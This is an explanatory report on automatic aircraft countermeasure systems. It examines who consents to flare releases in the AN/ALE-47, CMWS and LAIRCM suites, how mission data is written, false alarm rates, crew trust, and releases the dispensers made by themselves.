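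The Army's next warner is the Improved Threat Detection System (ITDS). JED (2025), an electronic warfare trade journal, reported that it would use machine learning and "threat agnostic" algorithms to help cue countermeasures. These algorithms look for anything that behaves like a threat, without needing to match it to a known missile. This should help against new missiles, but more harmless objects may fit the broader definition of a threat.

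According to The Aviationist's *Northrop Grumman Advances to Phase II* (2025), the first phase ended in May 2025 after just over 51 hours of flight tests. Even with no false alarms, those tests would only have shown a rate below about one per 17 hours. Taylor (2026), in *Improved threat detection system to be developed for U.S. Army*, reported that Northrop Grumman had won the contract for the second phase. The company says its sensor can identify drones, rocket-propelled grenades and small-arms fire as well as missiles. Flares don't work against bullets, so the software has to reliably identify the type of threat as well as detect it.

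The older technology will remain for some time. The Army requested $107 million for fiscal 2027 to develop aircraft protection, up from $61 million, and *Inside the Army's Blockbuster Aircraft Survivability Budget Request* (Host, 2026) lists CMWS among the investments.

Open research shows little about how well missile warners that use machine learning work, because academics rarely have real missile recordings. In *YOLOv5-based Passive Missile Detection using simulated Solar Blind Ultraviolet Signatures*, Nasir, Liaquat and colleagues used simulated missiles to develop a detector based on a standard image-recognition network. A detector that does well on simulated data can still fail on clutter that the simulation left out.

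A classifier's score can also be too high to use directly in the C ÷ (C + L) rule if missiles are rarer in flight than in its training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and clutter, and it gives a detection a well-calibrated score of 99 per cent. In flight, where there may be 2,000 clutter detections for every missile, the odds that the detection is a missile are 99 to 2,000, a probability of about 5 per cent. That is easily enough to justify flares when L = 10,000C. It is far too low when L = C, although a crew or commander who read the raw score might think the probability was high enough.

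An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to question the score. HENSOLDT (2026), a German sensor maker, announced in July that it would supply a two-colour infrared warner for the CA-1 Europa, an autonomous combat aircraft that Helsing is developing. The suite includes a decoy dispenser. HENSOLDT says that without a pilot to assess the threat, the aircraft needs a low false alarm rate so that it can react by itself.

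## Choosing a mode

A crew can decide before the flight how much the suite may do alone and set this with a mode switch, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has to act on whatever its warner declares. The AN/ALE-47 dispenser is a good example because its manuals are public and many types of aircraft carry it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Extant Aerospace wins $147 million ALE-47 countermeasure contract* lists the dispenser's four modes as automatic, semi-automatic, manual and bypass.

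The clearest definition of the modes is in *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a brochure from Symetrics Industries, which was then the U.S. government's prime contractor for the dispenser. It splits each release into steps and assigns each step to the crew or the system. The brochure has only one line on bypass, so the last row below also relies on the Chinook operator's manual.

| Mode | Who detects the threat | Who chooses type, quantity and timing | Who consents |
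|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Crew | Crew, from stored programs | Crew |
| Semi-automatic | System | System | Crew |
| Automatic | System | System | System |
| Bypass | Crew | Crew, one press at a time, with no stored program | Crew |

In this scheme, the semi-automatic and automatic modes differ only in who consents. In semi-automatic, a crew member approves a package that somebody else designed, including the type, number and spacing of the flares.

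Even in manual mode, the crew releases stored programs. On the Chinook, a pilot selects one of four on the control panel and releases it with the flare button on the control stick. The four buttons in the cabin release a separate program, program 6, regardless of the pilot's selection. Only bypass ignores the stored values, and Symetrics describes it as a backup in case the programmer fails.

*CMS*, a guide for a flight simulator modelled on the F-16, illustrates how consent could work in a cockpit. It is not an official manual. In semi-automatic mode, a voice calls "Counter" at each threat, and each press of a switch releases one program. In automatic mode, the pilot presses once and the dispenser responds to every later threat until the pilot cancels. Switching to manual does not cancel that approval, so if the pilot returns to automatic, releases resume at the next threat without another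 press. Because this approval covers missiles that nobody has fired yet, it is closer to choosing a setting than to consenting to a release.

### Semi-automatic on the Chinook

The U.S. Army's Chinook manual differs from the brochure in that it describes SEMI and AUTO in identical words. Both modes allow the crew to fire by hand, and both release flares "without operator action" when the AN/ALQ-156 radar warner detects a threat. A note in the flight procedures explains that "current programming" enables automatic release in SEMI whenever the warner's input switch is on. The U.S. Army's maintenance manual also says that the warner triggers releases in both modes.

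On this helicopter, the warner's switch determined whether flares were released without the crew, regardless of whether the pilot selected SEMI or AUTO. A pilot who had read only the brochure might select SEMI expecting a chance to refuse, but the flares would still be released automatically if the switch was on. If it was off, there would be no automatic release even in AUTO.

Both documents may be accurate, since Symetrics was describing what its product can do and the Army was describing one aircraft with one software load. The word "current" suggests that a later load could change what SEMI does without a change to the panel. Citizendium's *ALE-47*, an unreviewed encyclopedia article, supports this by listing rules about the two modes among the things technicians load into the dispenser. But it says that in semi-automatic the crew chooses the type and quantity and the system starts the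 release, which is almost the reverse of Symetrics' version. Symetrics, as the manufacturer, is the better source.

The Army may have programmed SEMI this way to save time, since waiting for consent takes a second or two, which is too long when a missile is launched from close range. The software could still hold different flare patterns for SEMI and AUTO, because technicians following the U.S. Army's maintenance procedure *TM 55-1520-240-T* check the release sequence separately in each mode. The manual is evidence that a mode's label can mislead, but current Chinooks may behave differently because the Army has since fitted them with newer warners.

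In automatic mode, the dispenser responds only to the sensors that feed it. The Chinook's panel has input switches for a radar warning receiver and a jammer, but the manual marks both "Not used", so the helicopter could respond automatically only to what the AN/ALQ-156 detected. BAE Systems lists six missile warners and 14 radar warning receivers that can work with the AN/ALE-47, so automatic mode on a fighter may also respond to threats that only a radar warning receiver detects.

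### What specialists decide before take-off

The Chinook's programmer runs two pieces of software, which technicians load through a port in the cabin. The operational flight program handles communications and calculations, and the mission data file, which users can change, holds the stored responses.

In the U.S. Air Force, specialist squadrons collect signals from enemy systems, analyse what they mean for each aircraft, rewrite the mission data files and send them to units. According to DVIDS, the 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron speeds this up with a "Mission Data Risk Matrix", which shows commanders how much risk they accept by fielding a file sooner. Commanders therefore weigh part of the risk of a bad response long before a crew meets the threat.

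Local rules set out who approves and loads software changes. The U.S. Air Force's *8FWI10-101* (2013), which applied to a fighter wing in South Korea, barred anyone from reprogramming an aircraft without the operations group commander's approval. A pilot who specialised in electronic combat briefed the commander on what a change would do. Messages about changes could arrive hours apart in an exercise or months apart for routine updates. The U.S. Air Force's *374AWI10-703* (2012), which applied to an airlift wing, had an electronic warfare specialist reprogram the dispenser, the missile warner and the laser jammer, so one person could load new software into all three.

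Another country's armed forces sometimes write the mission data. Wright, in *68th EWS brings EW support to warfighters around world*, describes an American squadron in Florida that supports 21 allied nations and has a section of 19 people who supply mission data to foreign buyers. The squadron had found program errors that nobody had noticed for more than 25 years. Wright does not link those errors to flare dispensers, but they show how long a mistake in this kind of software can last. An error in a mission data file repeats on every aircraft that carries it until somebody finds it, whereas a pilot who presses the wrong button spoils one release.

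Britain has tried to keep the reprogramming of its defensive aids under its own control. Valpolini (2018), in *Leonardo to provide UK defensive aids suite for British Army's new Apache*, reports that specialists at RAF Waddington can reprogram the Apache's suite without consulting another country. But Britain's F-35 files come from a laboratory on the same Florida base that hosts the American squadrons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

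By the time a Chinook takes off with its suite in AUTO, people have already decided most of what happens in a release. Engineers have set what evidence the warner needs to declare a missile, and specialists have written the flare pattern and the behaviour of each mode. The U.S. Army requires each dispenser to carry ten flares of each of three types, and crews may not fly into a threat area with any other mix unless the unit commander authorises it. The crew mainly chooses the mode and leaves the warner's switch on. In flight, the software only has to determine whether a detection counts as a missile and, if it does, apply the stored response.

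Deciding on a response in advance lets specialists test it on the ground and debate it for weeks, which is impossible when there are only three seconds to act. But they can plan only for threats they know about, and they cannot see whether a village or another helicopter is below the aircraft when it releases flares.

### What the crew can still stop

The Chinook crew has several controls over the dispenser, but few of them are useful once the warner has declared a missile.

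| Control | What it does before a declaration | What it can do after a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switch to OFF or standby | Prevents every release except jettison | Too late for the first flares; may cut short a long pattern |
| Warner input switch off | Prevents automatic releases; the crew can still fire by hand | Too late for the first flares |
| Inventory switches | Hold back one type of flare each | Too late for the first flares |
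| Safety pin | Cuts firing power, so nothing can leave, including by jettison | Almost nothing, because its switch is in the rear cabin |
| Weight-on-wheels lock | Prevents releases while the helicopter is on the ground | Nothing in flight |
| Jettison switch | Ejects every cartridge, if the pin is out and the wheels are off the ground | Adds flares and stops none |

In automatic mode, the programmer sends its command as soon as it has processed the warner's signal, and the pulse that fires a cartridge lasts 20 milliseconds. By the time a pilot has heard the alert, judged it false and reached for the panel between the seats, the first flares have gone. The firing buttons work in every mode, so the crew can add flares during an attack, but it has almost no way to withhold them.

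Any restraint has to come earlier, through the settings. The manual cautions crews to put the mode switch in OFF or standby for take-offs and landings, and suggests the safety pin as a further precaution. This protects people near the runway. But standby allows only tests, reprogramming, inventory checks and jettison, so the crew cannot fire even single flares by hand during the minutes when shoulder-fired missiles are most dangerous. The Army wrote "should", which leaves crews some room to do otherwise, and a crew leaving a hostile landing zone has a strong reason to.

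The weight-on-wheels lock involves the same trade-off. When a sensor on the rear landing gear detects that the helicopter is on the ground, the lock prevents flares from being released near ground crew and boarding troops, but it also leaves the parked helicopter without decoys. Technicians can override the lock with a NORMAL/BYPASS switch to test the dispenser, so leaving the switch in BYPASS after maintenance would remove the protection for people near the helicopter. A dispenser fault can release flares in any mode.

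The Army warns that departing from the three-type flare mix significantly reduces protection. A crew that turns off one type with an inventory switch to save it for later could weaken every response until it switches that type on again.

### European suites

British Army Apache crews have much the same choice as AN/ALE-47 crews. Military Periscope's *Helicopter Integrated Defensive Aids System (HIDAS)* lists manual, semi-automatic and automatic responses for the suite on the earlier AH-64D model. Its counterpart to the mission data file is the Pre-Flight Message. In a company release, *UK MOD Gives Operating Clearance For HIDAS Switch On* (2003), BAE Systems said the suite's effectiveness depended mainly on a valid message and on how well the equipment performed once installed. When the Ministry of Defence cleared the suite for the training squadron in June 2003, the ministry and BAE Systems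 were still working on the first operational message, which would contain the responses that front-line crews would depend on.

Manufacturers describe the Eurofighter Typhoon's suite mainly by what it does without the pilot. Scott (2023), in *Keeping Praetorian on Guard*, writes that the defensive aids computer can analyse and respond to several threats fully automatically, including by authorising particular jamming techniques. According to EuroDASS's *Praetorian Today*, the missile warner can trigger the chaff and flare dispensers automatically, and each nation writes its own mission data.

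A former Typhoon operator explains in BAE Systems' *Electrifying Typhoon* that the suite releases countermeasures by itself and recommends manoeuvres to the pilot. This division is sensible because releasing a decoy takes a fraction of a second and has little effect on the rest of the flight, while a hard turn could spoil an attack or take the aircraft towards another threat, and the pilot knows more about both than the suite does.

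The companies behind the suite are considering a more cautious approach to machine learning software that would recognise and jam unfamiliar radar signals. Phil Liddiard of Leonardo told Scott that such software would change too fast for a full safety clearance each time. The companies would instead load it beside the cleared system, with less authority at first, to give the pilot additional advice. The pilot would have to judge that advice in flight without a completed clearance to rely on. This might work against a distant radar, when the pilot has minutes to think, but it would help little against a missile three seconds away.

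### Lasers without a consent step

The Air Force's LAIRCM laser system has no setting in which the crew approves each use. *Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM) Systems Engineering Case Study* (Albery, 2012) lists the modes on its control panel as off, standby and operate. In operate mode, the whole sequence runs without the crew, so the crew in effect gives its approval by turning the switch to operate. In the Navy's version, according to DOT&E, the processor alerts the crew and directs the turret at the same moment.

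Acting without the crew's consent is easier to defend for a laser than for flares because, as with CIRCM, a needless burst of jamming has little consequence for the crew. The Navy can plan to use its system during ordinary take-offs and landings, when Chinook crews following their manual switch their flares off. LAIRCM has a weight-on-wheels lock, though, which stops both laser light and flare commands on the ground.

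The laser's processor can also release flares. According to Albery, on aircraft that carry both the laser and the AN/ALE-47 dispenser, the processor is connected directly to the dispenser and can order flares if no turret is free for a missile. The crew can choose whether this processor or the separate AN/AAR-47 warner triggers automatic flares. A crew that thinks of "operate" as a laser setting could therefore see flares released too. A light in front of the pilot comes on when the system has detected a missile or released flares.

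### Checking who decides on a given aircraft

An evaluator cannot learn who decides from the name on the switch. These checks will usually settle it:

1. Read the operator's manual for that aircraft and that software load, including the notes. On the Chinook, the sentence that mattered was a note among the steps for setting the switches.

2. Simulate a declaration on the ground while nobody touches the controls, in each mode, with the warner's switch on and then off. Any flare command that follows is a release without consent. The Army already has most of the equipment. In its Chinook procedure, test sets count the firing commands, and technicians compare the sequence with the mission data file. Another part of *TM 55-1520-240-T* has them set the landing gear switch to BYPASS, which lets the dispenser operate on the ground.

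3. Find out who wrote the mission data file, when, and which commander approved it. Ask what the suite does when a threat matches nothing in the file, and whether the response changes when few flares remain.

4. Trace every connection that can trigger the dispenser. If a laser processor can order flares, test whether the dispenser's own mode switch blocks that order.

5. Time the crew. Seat the pilots in their harnesses and flying gloves, sound the alert, and measure how long they take to reach each control that could stop a release. Compare that with the time from declaration to the first flare. The Black Hawk pilots who struggled to reach CIRCM's controls would have failed this test whatever the panel offered.

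6. Establish which events the crew hears about. Liddiard expects future Typhoon software to work out what an enemy radar is doing, which would help determine whether the pilot needs an alert at all. Fewer alerts would make a busy cockpit calmer, but a pilot cannot object to a response without knowing that it is happening.

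## Why crews leave the system on automatic

A crew that distrusts its suite can set the dispenser to manual and fire flares by hand. Armed forces rarely publish how often crews do this. The complaints about countermeasures that reached the American press in 2003 were about helicopters that lacked the equipment, and nobody quoted in the reports objected to automatic release.

Crews have five plausible reasons to accept automatic release. They have no time to do anything else, their own lives are at stake, a needless flare does them little harm, they see the result at once, and they can still turn the suite off. These reasons vary in strength, and some depend on having a crew aboard.

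### No time to do otherwise

Given the time budget described earlier, the suite can release flares in time when the crew may not. That is a good reason to leave it on automatic, though the flares may still fail.

On 2 November 2003 insurgents near Fallujah hit a U.S. Army National Guard Chinook with a shoulder-fired missile, killing 16 soldiers aboard and injuring 26. The Los Angeles Times' *Portable Missiles May Rise as Threat* reported that investigators were initially considering whether the helicopter had no flares or could not release them. Arab News' *US Helicopter Had Standard Defense* (2003) reported that an Army spokesman confirmed on 5 November that it carried the AN/ALQ-156 radar warner and a flare dispenser, as did a second Chinook flying nearby.

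The best public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Some Copters in Iraq Lacked Missile Defense*, published later that month, cites officials who said the Chinook fired its flares but they did not deflect the missile. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003) claims that the countermeasures apparently malfunctioned and that poor maintenance was suspected, but it names no source. Both accounts could be true if a fault delayed the flares or cut the pattern short.

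The officials did not say whether the warner or a crew member triggered the release, or how long before impact it came. Inside Defense reported that the Army would spend three to four months investigating why the missile got through, and that investigators were interviewing scores of witnesses, including soldiers in an aircraft behind the Chinook. All the press accounts cited above date from before that inquiry could have finished.

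Protection also depends on the type of missile. FlightGlobal suggested the missile used was an SA-7 or an SA-14. Flares can often distract the first-generation SA-7, but the SA-14 has a cooled seeker that is harder to fool. Flight International reported that two senators, Dick Durbin and Tom Harkin, wrote to the defence secretary that the AN/ALQ-156 might protect less well against some missiles than others.

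None of these explanations gives a crew much reason to prefer firing by hand. If the flares left too late, waiting for a person to fire them would probably have made them later still. If the missile did not respond to them, firing them by hand would have made no difference. Hand firing would have helped only if a lookout saw the missile before the warner detected it, and a crew can still fire by hand with the suite on automatic.

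### The crew's own lives

The people who choose the mode are usually aboard the aircraft, so they have a strong incentive to accept anything that might save it. Durbin said military sources had told him that some National Guard crews flew in Iraq for almost six months without complete anti-missile systems. In KSL's *Was Downed Helicopter Properly Equipped?*, he says the crews tried to get the equipment "from any source imaginable". The Pentagon later told him that six of the 14 helicopters in the combined Illinois and Iowa unit had flown without it until mid-September. Durbin was making a political case with second-hand information, but the Pentagon's figures support his main claim.

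The losses that autumn also show how fear of one threat can shape what an army buys. In the 21 days from 25 October, insurgents are believed to have brought down six Army helicopters. By FlightGlobal's count, five of those attacks involved rocket-propelled grenades, which a missile warner and flares do not stop. PBS (2004) counted 39 soldiers killed in three Black Hawks and the Chinook in November, so 23 of them died in the Black Hawks.

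FlightGlobal thought that the single missile attack, in which an automatic system failed to save a helicopter, might have affected the Army's leaders most. Within three weeks the acting secretary of the Army, Les Brownlee, had made active self-protection the service's top acquisition priority. To get a better automatic system sooner, he approved initial production of CMWS and its companion laser jammer, ATIRCM, which had stayed funded since 2002 only because Congress kept adding money. The laser was unfinished, so the Army wired helicopters for CMWS first. It also obtained $28 million to replace its ageing M-130 dispensers.

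The U.S. Army's *Investigators Studying Latest Army Helo Cases to Prevent Future Incidents* reports that the Army eventually spent more than $2 billion on survivability equipment and fitted CMWS to all its forward-deployed aircraft. It also reports that the Army lost over 120 helicopters in the "war on terror", about a quarter of them to enemy action. The rest, roughly 90, were lost to other causes, such as accidents. A suite that startles or distracts pilots near the ground could add to those losses, so even a crew that cares only about its own survival has a reason to want few false alarms.

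The crew's stake in its own survival doesn't show that automatic release serves anyone else's interests. The troops in the back of a Chinook would probably make the same choice as the pilots, but people living under the flight path don't benefit from the flares and may have to put out fires started by them.

### A needless flare costs little

How much a false alarm matters to the crew depends mostly on how many flares are left. If a Chinook carries its full load of 120 flares and releases six at each alarm, one false alarm every 10 hours would waste an average of about two flares on a 3-hour flight. One every hour would waste 18, or 15 per cent of the load. In both cases the crew would have little reason to switch out of automatic.

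False alarms probably come in clusters, so some flights will have many more than the average. If the warner raised one every five minutes, the dispensers would be empty after 100 minutes, and the crew might then have no flares left for a real missile. A crew on such a flight should turn off automatic release while a few flares remain, or change its route.

Flares also show an attacker where the aircraft is, which does the most harm on a dark night over ground that the crew hoped to cross unseen. A laser avoids most of these drawbacks. The argument that a needless response does little harm is therefore strong for a laser and good for flares while alarms are rare, but it weakens with every needless release.

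### A visible and immediate result

The crew sees the flares leave and knows within seconds whether the aircraft has survived. Few automated systems give their users such quick feedback. But a false alarm looks much the same as a successful defence, because either way the flares burn and nothing hits the aircraft.

The combat claims for CMWS are hard to assess. In 2008 Colonel Kennedy Jenkins, who directed the programme, told the U.S. Army's own news service that there were "many reports of pilots having been saved by their CMWS". More than 500 aircraft in the region carried the system and had flown a total of over 551,000 hours in combat theatres. Jenkins did not say how many missiles had been fired or how many aircraft had been hit.

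Under the earlier assumption of one missile every 20,000 hours and one false alarm every 10, that much flying would produce about 28 missiles and 55,000 false alarms. If crews mistook just one false alarm in 1,000 for an attack, they would report about 55 rescues that never happened, twice the number of real missiles. With one missile every 200 hours, there would be about 2,750 missiles, and 55 mistaken reports would hardly matter. "Many reports" is much better evidence in the second case, but the Army keeps the real rates secret.

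Some real missiles would have missed even without flares, and a crew cannot tell which ones. Crews who died when the system failed could not report the failure.

BAE Systems, which makes ATIRCM, made a similar claim for it in a press release (BAE Systems 2011). The company said the laser had already defeated heat-seeking missiles in the six months since it entered service on the Chinook fleet. An executive described an engagement in which several missiles were fired at Chinooks. The release gives no date or count and doesn't explain how the company knew the laser was responsible. CMWS also releases flares, which may have decoyed some of the missiles, and others may have missed.

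When the Army retired the system in 2026, its engineers praised its reliability and the DVIDS article credited it with saving lives in several theatres, again without giving a count. High reliability means that the laser kept working, but doesn't show that it made missiles miss.

Jenkins also said that pilots felt safer with CMWS because they knew that no shoulder-fired missile would bring them down, though no suite can guarantee that. After the 2003 loss, Pentagon officials told reporters that the Chinook's system was not 100 per cent effective. Pilots who took Jenkins literally might fly lower or use the same route more often, and so lose some of the protection.

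Better evidence would compare how often missiles hit aircraft with and without the suite, on similar routes and against similar missiles. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from testimonials.

### A switch that still turns it off

An off switch makes the choice reversible. A pilot who finds the missile warner unreliable can go back to manual on the next flight, or turn off automatic release before crossing a town. Once the warner has declared a missile, it is too late to turn off automatic release, so the switch protects the crew far better against repeated false alarms than against any single one.

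The switch is a safeguard only if crews use it when they should, and there is little public evidence about whether they do. Some distrust is on record, since the Army restricted CMWS in 2005 and FAS expected crews to need time to trust the AN/ALE-47. Neither example shows how often crews switch a system off.

Crews could plausibly learn to ignore the alert after repeated false alarms. At the rates assumed earlier, more than 98 per cent of pilots would fly 100 missions without encountering a missile, so every alarm they heard in combat would be false.

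What this does to their safety depends on the mode:

- In semi-automatic, a pilot who approves only half of the alerts gets at most half of the protection. One who approves all of them gets the same flares as in automatic, a second or two later.
- In automatic, a pilot who has stopped listening still gets every flare. The loss is the evasive manoeuvre and the warning to other aircraft.

False alarms therefore make semi-automatic mode less attractive, because its one advantage is that the crew checks the warnings, and crews stop doing this well after repeated false alarms. A crew that has lost patience has better reasons to choose automatic or switch the suite off. Leaving the switch in automatic is also poor evidence that a crew trusts the warner, because the suite would release the same number of flares whether the crew relied on the warner or ignored it.

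A unit could check whether a crew still heeds the warner by recording the mode on every flight and whether the pilots manoeuvred or made a radio call after each alert. If the manoeuvres stop while countermeasure releases continue, the crew is no longer heeding the warnings.

### Studies of pilots' trust

Researchers who study trust in the cockpit have looked mostly at automation that flies the aircraft or plans its route. The nearest equivalent to an automatic dispenser is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of a fighter and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, is a case study of how culture, organisation and the system's capability shaped trust and reliance among the experimental test pilots who flew with Auto-GCAS.

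Most of the reasons for accepting automatic flares also apply to Auto-GCAS. The pilot has almost no time to react, will die if nobody acts, and sees the result immediately. A mistaken activation is more serious, though, because it takes control from the pilot, whereas a needless flare does not. Pilots who accept Auto-GCAS should therefore accept an automatic flare dispenser more readily. Test pilots may not be representative of ordinary crews, because their job is to evaluate unfamiliar equipment and they know more about how it works.

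*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* identifies common themes in 14 semi-structured interviews with U.S. Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might go on trusting it after it had acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, similar behaviour would probably lower their trust. To trust the machine again, they would want to understand its processing, and they worried about whether they could.

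Fourteen interviews can show how some pilots think about a problem, but not how many think that way or what they would do under fire. If the pattern holds for countermeasures, crews may forgive early false alarms from a new warner but be less patient with one that has been in service for years. Warners that use machine learning would make trust harder to repair, because their false alarms are harder to explain to crews.

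Crews can trust automation too much as well as too little. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a French study, collected data on fighter pilots using an AI system that plans flight paths, and derived design principles from cases of both. A crew that trusts its defensive suite too little turns off equipment that would have helped, while one that trusts it too much flies into danger the equipment cannot handle, such as gunfire or rocket-propelled grenades.

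*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines how a pilot divides attention between other work and watching an autopilot that manoeuvres the fighter, and explores ways to adjust the pilot's attention and trust without adding much workload. A flare release is over too quickly for anyone to supervise, so a crew's attention is more useful beforehand, when they can check the mode, the remaining flares and whether the warner is working.

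None of this research measures how many false alarms it takes before crews stop responding to a missile warner. A simulator experiment could do so by exposing groups of crews to different false alarm rates and then attacking each crew only once, because after one attack a crew expects another. The experiment would need about 60 crews in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct responses from 90 to 70 per cent. The need for so many trained aircrew may be part of the reason that small interview studies are more common.

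### Which reasons survive without a crew

The F-15EX, a new American fighter, entered service without a missile warning system, although its designers had made provision for one, D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Looks To Finally Add Missile Warning System To F-15EX*. The danger to its pilots was not enough by itself to get one fitted. The Air Force opened a search for a system to detect heat-seeking missiles on 29 September, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Seeks Defensive Upgrade For F-15EX*. Trevithick (2026), in *F-15EX May Finally Get Missile Warning System The USAF Originally Skimped On*, calls the omission of a warning system increasingly glaring.

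The F-15EX has places for six sensors that would together see in every direction, with the cables and cooling already installed, according to Báo Mới's *F-15EX Mỹ sắp được bổ sung hệ thống cảnh báo tên lửa*, a Vietnamese news report. Its existing electronic warfare suite deals mainly with threats that transmit, which heat-seeking missiles do not. The Air Force wants a system that alerts the crew to threatening missiles while limiting distracting false alarms. It is still researching the market and has not committed to buying anything.

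A crew can choose how far to trust a missile warner only if its aircraft has one. Singapore was the first country to have one on the F-15. Airforce Technology's *Boeing selects BAE Systems for ROKAF F-15K electronic warfare system* reports that the U.S. State Department approved the sale of 70 AN/AAR-57 warners, the same CMWS that the Army uses, for South Korea's F-15K upgrade.

Helsing's CA-1 Europa has no crew, so the five reasons for leaving the system on automatic apply differently to it. HENSOLDT will supply three of its compact infrared missile warners for the aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Infrared missile warning systems from Hensoldt to equip Helsing autonomous combat aircraft*.

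Lack of time would be an even stronger reason to leave the system on automatic if a remote operator had to consent, because the alert and the reply would both have to cross a radio link. Using the round figures, a person has 1.5 seconds to respond to a launch from 2 km. A delay of half a second each way would cut that to 0.5 seconds, which is less than the fastest response to a cockpit warning reported earlier.

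An uncrewed aircraft has no lives aboard to protect, though other people may still depend on its mission. If the crew accounted for nine-tenths of the loss in the earlier example, removing them would raise the threshold for releasing flares tenfold, as adding an effective laser did. The assumed warner's average alarm would then no longer justify a release when missiles are rare, but it easily would in heavy fighting, where about 5 per cent of alarms are real.

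Flares can start fires whether or not the aircraft has a crew. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to notice that flares are running low over a city, so engineers have to build that judgement into the software, for example by raising the threshold for releasing flares as the supply runs down.

No pilot reports being saved by the system, so engineers would have to rely on recorded sensor data. That data could be better evidence than a pilot's impression if the aircraft returns or transmits it before being lost.

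An operator can still choose the mode before take-off, but changing it in flight depends on a radio link, which an enemy is most likely to jam where missiles are also most common.

The main reasons for automatic release from an uncrewed aircraft are therefore speed of response and the price of the aircraft. Its operator can more easily decide to hold back the flares over a town and accept a greater risk of losing the aircraft, because it has no crew to be killed.

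## Handling releases with no missile

An aircraft can release flares when there is no missile for two reasons. Either the warner declares a missile that isn't there and the dispenser responds as designed, or the dispenser fires without a command. The crew sees much the same thing in both cases. Turning off automatic release stops false alarms from releasing flares, but it may not stop a faulty dispenser.

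### False alarms from CMWS

The fullest public record of a false alarm problem concerns CMWS, the U.S. Army's ultraviolet missile warner. The Army investigated the problem early, exposing the warner to simulated missile plumes and sources of false alarms at Concord, New Hampshire, in November 2003. According to DOT&E's *Suite of Integrated Infrared Countermeasures (SIIRCM)*, the test gave valuable information about which sources affected the warner and how well it detected plumes at different distances.

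Helicopter losses in Iraq that same month made the need for the warner urgent, and from then on the Army tested CMWS while buying it. In fiscal 2004, live firings at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida exposed a serious operational problem, which DOT&E did not describe. Engineers changed the software, tested it in a computer model of the whole system, and saw better results against live missiles in July 2004.

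In October 2004 the Army fired more live missiles at the aerial cable range at White Sands, New Mexico, to assess whether the sensor could detect a real missile in flight and cue the dispenser in time, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2005. The Army used this test to support sending CMWS to war in January 2005. Firing missiles at a range shows whether a warner misses them, but it reveals little about false alarms, which take many hours of flying over ordinary ground to show up. The New Hampshire test had covered false alarms, but the landscape there is very different from Iraq's.

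During fiscal 2005 the Army sent 50 Black Hawk-family helicopters, 13 Chinooks and five C-12s (small propeller transports), all fitted with CMWS, to the Middle East and Central Asia. The system gave so many false alarms that the Army stopped using it for a time. DOT&E does not report the false alarm rate or how long the halt lasted.

Under the assumptions used earlier, crews would have done better to release flares at every alarm, even with one false alarm every 10 flight hours. The decision therefore implies either that the false alarm rate in theatre was far higher than that, or that commanders thought each needless release did more harm than the loss of a few flares.

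### What each fix gave up

The Army first gave crews more training, then let them use CMWS again while monitoring the system closely. Training is quick and needs no new hardware, but it cannot make a warner better at telling a missile from clutter. DOT&E does not say what the crews learned. If they learned when to turn automatic release off, they gave up some protection while it was off.

The Army and its contractor also rushed a software upgrade, and the Army assessed the changes between May and August 2005. This delayed the formal operational test from April 2005 to early fiscal 2006. Crews were therefore flying with CMWS in a war zone at least eight months before that test.

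The upgrade led to a software load designed to perform well against a reduced list of threats, the ones that mattered most in the current deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan. DOT&E doesn't explain how a shorter list reduces false alarms, but the likely reason is that fewer harmless lights will resemble a missile on the list.

The earlier assumptions also show when a shorter list is worth having. They gave 2,000 false alarms and one real missile in 20,000 flight hours, and made losing the aircraft 10,000 times as bad as a needless release. Suppose that dropping some missile types halves the false alarms, which saves 1,000 needless releases. If the dropped types make up a share s of all launches, the warner will miss s missiles on average over the same hours, at a cost equal to s × 10,000 needless releases. The saving and the loss are equal when s is 0.1:

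1,000 = s × 10,000

On these figures, the shorter list is better only while the dropped types account for fewer than one launch in ten. The limit is higher if the warner still detects some of those launches. Choosing the shorter list depends on knowing which missiles the enemy has, and those can change faster than the software.

The formal test took place in late 2005, on the Chinook and the Black Hawk. In 2006 DOT&E found CMWS operationally effective and suitable for Iraq and Afghanistan, and better there than the older warner it replaced. Elsewhere it had "substantial effectiveness limitations", and DOT&E wanted more development and testing before the Army used it in any other war. CMWS also passed on the Apache, with limits caused by how it was fitted to that helicopter.

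A year later, the Army's operational reports led DOT&E to recommend re-examining the threats in Iraq and Afghanistan and whether they exposed limits in CMWS. DOT&E did not say publicly what had changed, but its advice concerned the assumption behind the shorter list. By then about 760 aircraft carried the system. The test of a version for the full threat list had meanwhile been postponed from fiscal 2007 to 2008 and then to 2010. The software still needs work. In fiscal 2024, testers simulated missiles to evaluate another CMWS update and its cueing of the CIRCM laser, according to DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*.

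An evaluator who reads "effective" in a test report should ask which missiles the system was tested against and over what ground. If a unit moves to another region with the same software, a missile warner that was reliable and gave few false alarms may start to miss missiles and give more false alarms.

### Dispensers that fire by themselves

In March 2005 StrategyPage reported that the AN/ALE-47, by then on more than 5,000 American aircraft, had for years occasionally released flares without a command. This happened so rarely that nobody searched seriously for the cause until flying hours rose after 2001 and burning flares became a danger to people in Iraq. An Air Force team then found a well-hidden software error. The Air Force had fixed it on the C-130 and was working on other aircraft, whose software differed slightly. StrategyPage names no source for this account.

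The U.S. Navy's maintenance magazine provides official evidence of such releases, though it does not mention a software error. In *Maintenance and ORM*, Ortiz describes the subject as a problem that recurs every couple of years. An accompanying article by George Alston of a Navy electronic warfare support team quotes an official report on a CH-53E, a large transport helicopter that returned from an armed mission with a faulty AN/ALE-47 dispenser. The helicopter's commander told the technicians that the dispenser had released flares in flight without a command, although its circuit breakers were out and the control panel was on standby.

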